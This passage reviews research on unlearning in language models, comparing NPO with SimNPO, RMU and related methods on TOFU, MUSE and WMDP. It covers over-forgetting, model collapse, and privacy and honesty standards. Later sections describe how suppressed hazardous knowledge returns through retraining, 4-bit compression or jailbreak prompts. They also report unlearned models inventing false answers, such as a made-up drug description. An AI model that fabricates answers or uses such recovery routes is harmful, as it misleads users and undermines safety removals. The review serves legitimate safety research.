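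The tests behind these results were less demanding than they sound. The public data has paraphrased and wrong answers for only some of the questions, so the researchers computed forget quality on the standard 10% forget set even for the larger tasks. At 90%, the test therefore samples from only 400 of the 3,600 forgotten questions. The retain set at 90% consists of the 400 questions that the benchmark reserves for measuring utility, so the retain loss trains on the same examples that supply three of the nine utility scores. The researchers also tuned the retain weight for the larger tasks, but used standard weights for the rival methods in the 50% comparison.

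### What a high p-value leaves open

The NPO paper's main comparison reports each method at the epoch where its forget quality was highest. Finding that epoch requires a retrained model, which a real user would not have. This choice probably helps gradient ascent more than NPO, which stays near its best forget quality. It therefore doesn't explain NPO's lead, but it makes all the methods look easier to use than they are.

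A high p-value means that the test failed to find a difference between two models, not that they are the same, and small samples make such a failure more likely. By the standard approximation, the largest gap $D$ that still passes at 0.05 is about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ for $n$ questions. This is 0.30 on the 1% task, which has 40 questions, and 0.14 on the 5% task, which has 200. On the 10% task, Zhang and his co-authors sampled at most 300 questions, and the limit for 300 is 0.11. A model could pass the 1% task with a difference that would fail it on the others, so nearly perfect forget quality on the 1% task is weak evidence that the models are the same.

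The test also uses only the Truth Ratio, so a model can pass while its answers contain stray German words. Cho, Hwang and colleagues, in *Reference-specific unlearning metrics can hide the truth*, report that forget quality is highly sensitive to the choice of reference answers and may obscure whether a model has forgotten. They argue for comparing the overall behavior of the unlearned and retrained models instead.

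The small classifier experiment in the NPO paper partly avoids the problem, because the researchers directly measured the distance between the predictions of the unlearned and retrained models. Every method except IDK+RT came very close to the retrained model on the forget set within 1,200 steps. NPO+RT offered the best trade-off between closeness on the forget set and the retain set, and NPO alone beat gradient ascent alone. DPO with a retain loss was also stable, so resistance to collapse is not unique to NPO.

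### OpenUnlearning's ranking

The most direct challenge to NPO's record on TOFU comes from Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*. They compared eight methods on the 10% task using a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, and allowed each method 27 trials to find good settings. Each method received three scores:

- Memorization, on which higher means less remaining knowledge, combines four measures of how well the model reproduces or prefers the forgotten answers.
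- Privacy uses four membership inference attacks, which try to tell from a model's confidence whether a text was in its training data. A method scores well if the attacks give similar results on its model and on the retrained one.
- Utility combines TOFU's model utility with a test for gibberish in answers to forget-set questions.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. The table shows four of the methods and the retrained model. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) makes a model forget by disturbing its internal activations.

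| Model | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| GA+RT | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

NPO kept nearly all of the model's utility but did very badly on privacy. The model's privacy score was 0.10 before unlearning, so by this measure NPO left it slightly further from the retrained model than before.

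This is compatible with good forget quality, because the two tests measure different things. Membership inference attacks use the absolute probability of the text, so they can detect when unlearning makes an answer far less likely than it would be for a model that had never seen it. The Truth Ratio compares a correct answer with wrong ones that share its template, so it hardly changes if all of them become less likely together. NPO's memorization score of 0.52, well above the retrained model's 0.31, also suggests that it forgot too much.

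The tuning procedure probably contributed. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by the harmonic mean of memorization and utility. They left out privacy because a developer without a retrained model could not measure it. That criterion rewards forgetting without limit, so it tends to select settings that forget too much. The NPO model in their ranking also differs in size and settings from the one that reached a forget quality of 0.79 in *Simplicity Prevails*, so its privacy score may not apply to that model.

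Dorna and colleagues warn that the ranking depends on how the scores are combined. When the privacy score is left out, GA+RT moves from last place to first, NPO rises to fourth and SimNPO falls from first to sixth. This alternative ranking is hard to defend, because the retrained model would get only 0.47 by the same formula. (The appendix repeats the retrained model's 0.58 from the main ranking.) These figures come from the preprint. The final NeurIPS version covers 13 algorithms instead of nine. On their conference slides, Dorna and colleagues still put SimNPO first but call the ranking "highly variable".

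They also tested 12 metrics by training 30 models with the forget-set facts and 30 without them, then checking how well each metric separated the two groups. A modified Truth Ratio did best, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This supports TOFU's choice of measure, although it does not test the p-value that TOFU derives from it.

The Truth Ratio did worse when the researchers trained unlearned models on the forget set again, scoring 0.43 for robustness to relearning. A score of 1 means that the metric recovers no faster in an unlearned model than in one that never had the knowledge. Knowledge can therefore return unusually quickly even when the Truth Ratio is low after unlearning. The membership inference attacks behind NPO's poor privacy score separated the two groups of models well, with scores between 0.81 and 0.93. However, they were less robust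 when the researchers stored the model's weights at lower precision, scoring only 0.48 to 0.61, compared with 0.92 for the Truth Ratio.

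## Does NPO remove knowledge or suppress it?

TOFU's invented authors are an easy case in one respect, because a model learns about them from one short round of fine-tuning. Knowledge from long documents or from a model's original training is harder to isolate, and two other benchmarks test how well methods remove it. MUSE covers news articles and the Harry Potter novels, and WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. NPO can stop a model from reciting an article or picking the right answer in these tests, but there is good evidence that some of the knowledge survives. On WMDP, NPO also seriously damages the model's other abilities.

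### News articles and novels

MUSE measures verbatim recall by how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the original, and knowledge by the model's answers to questions about the content. It also has a privacy score, which is zero when an attacker finds no more trace of the forget set in the unlearned model than in the retrained one. *Simplicity Prevails* reports these results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the News task, where NPO and SimNPO include a retain loss:

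| Model | Verbatim recall, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.29 | 62.93 | 54.31 | −98.71 |
| Retrained | 20.75 | 33.32 | 53.79 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20.14 |
| GA+RT | 4.85 | 31.29 | 28.21 | 108.12 |
| NPO | 2.53 | 56.93 | 37.58 | 108.91 |
| SimNPO | 2.34 | 44.84 | 39.65 | 72.93 |

After unlearning with NPO, the model scores far below the retrained model on verbatim recall of the forget set but still far above it on knowledge of that set. The knowledge score would have to fall by about 30 points to match the retrained model, and NPO lowers it by only 6. The model's knowledge of the retain set falls by more, almost 17 points.

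NPO's privacy score has the opposite sign from the original model's and is slightly further from zero. This suggests that NPO made the forgotten text too unlikely, as does its poor privacy score in OpenUnlearning's ranking.

The gap between recall and knowledge probably arises because NPO lowers the probability of particular sentences, while a model can state the same fact in many other words. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) makes the related criticism that NPO's loss does not specify the scope of what the model should forget, and that its weak effect can leave unwanted knowledge in place.

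NPO can also make a model forget too much. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, ran it on the Harry Potter task and got a knowledge score of 2.10 on the forget set, far below the 28.90 that *Simplicity Prevails* reports for the retrained model.

They then compressed the unlearned model by storing each weight in 4 bits, and the score rose to 30.30. Compression adds no information about the novels, so the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights. Rounding the weights may have cancelled small changes that unlearning had made to them. But the score rose only to about the retrained model's level, well below the original model's 58.32. The recovered knowledge may therefore have been mostly general knowledge that NPO should not have removed.

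### Hazardous knowledge

In WMDP, unlike in TOFU and MUSE, the model acquired the knowledge during its original training. There is normally no copy of the model trained without the hazardous texts to compare against, so the benchmark uses four-option multiple-choice questions instead. A method succeeds if accuracy falls to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, while scores on general tests such as MMLU stay the same.

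Gu and colleagues tested nine methods on WMDP's biology questions. The loss of general knowledge they found after NPO came with a complete loss of instruction-following, from 99% to 0 on one model, and the output consisted of repeated tokens. Their results for general ability are as follows:

| Method | MMLU, Zephyr 7B | Instruction-following, Zephyr 7B | MMLU, Llama 3 8B | Instruction-following, Llama 3 8B |
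|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 99.0% | 63.8 | 100.0% |
| GA+RT | 42.6 | 0.0% | 46.2 | 89.8% |
| NPO | 43.7 | 0.0% | 50.6 | 76.4% |
| SimNPO | 49.5 | 95.4% | 55.8 | 0.8% |
| RMU | 57.5 | 98.4% | not reported | not reported |

The Zephyr result for NPO looks like catastrophic collapse, which NPO was supposed to prevent. Tuning may explain part of it. Gu and his co-authors downloaded the NPO models from Hugging Face rather than training them themselves. The methods also rank differently depending on the starting model. SimNPO preserves instruction-following on Zephyr and destroys it on Llama 3, while GA+RT does the reverse. The loss functions alone can hardly explain this, so the settings probably matter a great deal.

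On the present evidence, careful tuning can avoid the total breakdown seen on Zephyr, but NPO still reduces general ability much more than RMU does on the hazardous-knowledge task. Fan and his co-authors trained Llama 3 with 12 methods and searched over learning rates, weights on the retain loss and, for NPO, values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1. NPO and RMU both brought accuracy on the hazardous questions close to guessing, at 28% and 27%, but the NPO model scored 46% on MMLU and the RMU model 60%. A larger $\beta$ than those tested, which would make the push on each example fade sooner, might do less harm.

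RMU pushes a model's activations on the forget set toward a random vector. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the activation for token $t$ at a chosen middle layer, $u$ a fixed random vector and $c$ a positive number that sets its length. For texts $x$ of $L(x)$ tokens, RMU minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{FG}}}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t\in x}\left\|h_\theta(t)-c\,u\right\|_2^2\right],$$

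usually with a second term that keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. As *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) describes it, this scrambles the model's internal representation of the forgotten subject. The loss gives the activations a definite place to go, and the push on them shrinks as they get there. NPO's loss only makes the forgotten text less likely and leaves open what the model should produce instead.

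RMU's advantage may depend on the task. In the OpenUnlearning comparison on TOFU, RMU kept much less utility than NPO. On WMDP, the forget set consists of biosecurity papers and the retain set of general text from Wikipedia, so the two are easy to distinguish. TOFU's forget and retain sets both contain short biographies in the same style, so scrambling the activations for one probably disturbs the other.

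### Multiple-choice tests and free answers

A multiple-choice test compares the scores a model gives to the letters A to D, so it produces a result even if the model would never write any of them. In an example from Fan and colleagues, the models unlearned with NPO and RMU both chose the same wrong option, which counts as successful forgetting. When asked to write the answer, the NPO model repeated "@nate", and the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone".

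RMU changed how the four answer letters ranked but left their scores in the normal range. NPO pushed all four scores close to zero and gave much higher scores to meaningless tokens. Its accuracy was near chance because the model had largely stopped answering questions.

Gu and colleagues found the same problem by adding a fifth option, "I don't know". The Llama 3 model unlearned with NPO chose it 71.0% of the time, and 71.1% of the time when its text was replaced with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. In a further test with the options in random order, NPO's rates for both sentences fell to slightly below 20%, about what guessing would give. The model had been avoiding the first four positions, regardless of what the fifth option said.

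Over-forgetting also affects tasks unrelated to the forget set. Fan and his co-authors measured general ability with three multiple-choice tests and two that require written answers, one on following instructions and one on school mathematics. NPO and RMU had similar averages on the multiple-choice tests, but NPO did far worse on the written ones. Some of the damage was still visible in the multiple-choice results, where the 14-point gap on MMLU was large.

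Written answers can mislead in the other direction as a measure of forgetting. Fan and colleagues counted how often a model's answer implied the correct one. A broken model that writes gibberish gets an excellent score because its answers don't imply anything. This probably accounts for some of NPO's strong results on that measure. A forgetting score is therefore of little use without a score for general ability.

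### Whether forgotten knowledge returns

Further training can help distinguish removal from suppression. A model that has lost knowledge has to learn it again from data. If the knowledge is only suppressed, a little training on related material may bring it back, including facts that the material never mentions.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* divides unlearning into three levels, from suppression to removal. At the shallowest level, behavioral suppression, the model stops giving the information in response to ordinary questions. Attenuation goes further and weakens the internal traces of the information. True forgetting makes the model equivalent to the retrained model. The survey concludes that none of the methods it reviewed reliably achieves true forgetting.

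Several studies support that conclusion. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, cite an evaluation by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger that found recovery rates above 88% for leading methods. In their own experiments, they retrained unlearned models on part of the forgotten material and tested them on a separate part. With RMU, accuracy on cybersecurity questions fell from 57.6% to 28.7% during unlearning and rose to 54.6% after retraining. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, take such findings to suggest that unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it from the weights.

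NPO is also vulnerable to retraining. *Simplicity Prevails* retrained models on a fifth of TOFU's 5% forget set and found that forget quality declined with each pass. It declined faster for NPO than for SimNPO, and fastest when the retraining used the shortest answers. This fits the paper's view that NPO forgets short answers less thoroughly than long ones.

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for the fragility. They split a model's activations on the forget set into independent directions and ranked these by variance, which is how much the activations differ along each direction from one token to another. A few directions accounted for most of the variance. Unlearning mostly changed the activations along these dominant directions, and later training mostly reversed those same changes. In a simplified linear model of training, they derive the share of the change along direction $k$ that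 $T$ steps of further training undo:

$$\text{recovery}_k\approx 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a positive constant. By the time training has undone 95% of the change along one direction, it has undone only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Dominant directions carry patterns that many texts share, so almost any related text helps to restore them. The analysis covers NPO as well as RMU, but it is an approximation that works best when unlearning changes the model only a little.

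The researchers then built a method that concentrates its changes in low-variance directions. With the best version, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions rose only from 25.9% to 31.6% after further training, with almost no loss on MMLU. Fragility therefore seems avoidable.

Other evidence favors NPO. Fan and colleagues found that NPO, SimNPO and GA+RT generally resisted retraining on the forget set better than RMU and other methods that alter internal representations. Compressing the model to 4 bits left NPO's result on the hazardous questions unchanged at 28%, although it did change the result on the Harry Potter task. But when they fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks, NPO was less durable than RMU on the multiple-choice measure.

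Some of NPO's resistance may be a side effect of damage to the model. NPO and its relatives also held up better against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Fan and his co-authors suggest this may be because the models had partly lost the ability to write coherent answers. Damage could also explain the resistance to retraining, since a damaged model has to recover its general abilities before it can show any particular knowledge. A fair comparison would first match the methods on general ability.

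NPO+SAM, which some of the same researchers proposed earlier in 2025, tries to make NPO's forgetting last. SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) trains a model so that its loss stays low even when its weights change slightly. Applied to NPO, it minimizes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta+\delta)\approx\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)\|_2,$$

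where $\delta$ is a change to the weights and $\rho$ limits its size. The approximation holds for small $\rho$. The second term favors flat regions, in which a small step in any direction does little to undo the forgetting.

Reports conflict on how well SAM works. Fan and colleagues found that it made NPO more durable against retraining on the forget set and against unrelated fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues tested SAM with several losses and found that any improvement was small and inconsistent, and often came with a loss of utility. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the Llama 3 model unlearned with NPO+SAM answered 2 world-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 519 for plain NPO and 1,720 for the original model. The NPO+SAM model was again a downloaded one.

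### Fluent wrong answers

Removing knowledge completely would still not settle how the model should respond when someone asks about it. Zhang and colleagues want it to respond as the retrained model would, which on TOFU means with fluent false statements. They point out that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything has in some sense forgotten the data, but is no longer useful.

Gu and colleagues reject this standard. They call an unlearned model dishonest if it invents a substitute for the forgotten content, or if it says it doesn't know and then answers when asked again. Their example is Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of severe cardiovascular risks. The model unlearned with RMU made up a description of the drug, and the model unlearned with NPO produced repeated tokens. Someone who asks about a medicine is better off with an admission of ignorance than with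 either reply.

The objection is to the standard rather than to NPO in particular. The original Zephyr model declined to answer fewer than 2% of the hazardous biology questions, and a retrained model that guessed as often would fail the honesty test too. If developers trained their models to decline questions they can't answer, the retrained model would do so and the two standards would largely coincide. The model unlearned with NPO outputs repeated tokens on WMDP, which fails both standards.

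Training a model to say "I don't know" can also conceal knowledge the model still has. When Gu and his co-authors tested such a method on Llama 3, the model declined 15% of the open-ended questions, but its accuracy on the multiple-choice version fell only from 71.1% to 70.7%. This supports NPO's approach of lowering the probability of the answer.

Their own method, ReVa, combines forgetting with refusal. It first applies RMU, then trains the activations on forgotten topics toward a direction associated with admitting ignorance, rather than toward RMU's random vector. The resulting Zephyr model declined 61% of the questions at first and still declined 45% of all questions after a follow-up, with almost no loss on MMLU. In a longer test, the rate fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth, so stable refusal is difficult to achieve even with a method designed to produce it.

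### Privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge

Copyright requires the least from unlearning when the concern is that a model will reproduce protected text. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* considers behavioral suppression sufficient here under standard conditions. NPO does well on this count, with almost zero verbatim recall on MUSE News. The remaining factual knowledge matters less because copyright generally protects an article's wording, not its facts. If the complaint is that the developer trained on the text at all, the natural standard is the retrained model, which NPO does not match on MUSE News.

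For privacy, the case for the retrained model is stronger. A person who asks a company to delete their data wants the model to be as it would have been without that data. The survey considers suppression too weak here, because an attacker may be able to infer from the model's behavior whose data it once contained. A special refusal can also reveal this. If a model discusses other people freely but declines to talk about one private person, the refusal suggests that this person requested removal. But fluent falsehoods about a real person could harm them. The best reply would probably be to admit ignorance, as the model should for any private person it has never heard of.

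Hazardous knowledge needs durable removal, and resemblance to a retrained model is useful mainly as evidence of that. The survey lists true forgetting as the minimum defense. Durable removal matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can train them further. A company that keeps the weights private can control further training, so suppression gives it more protection, though not against a determined user who searches for prompts that get around it. The honesty standard suits the replies here, since a student with an innocent biology question should be told that the model cannot help rather than given an invented answer. However, honest replies do not make the removal more durable, and Gu and colleagues did not test ReVa extensively against further training.
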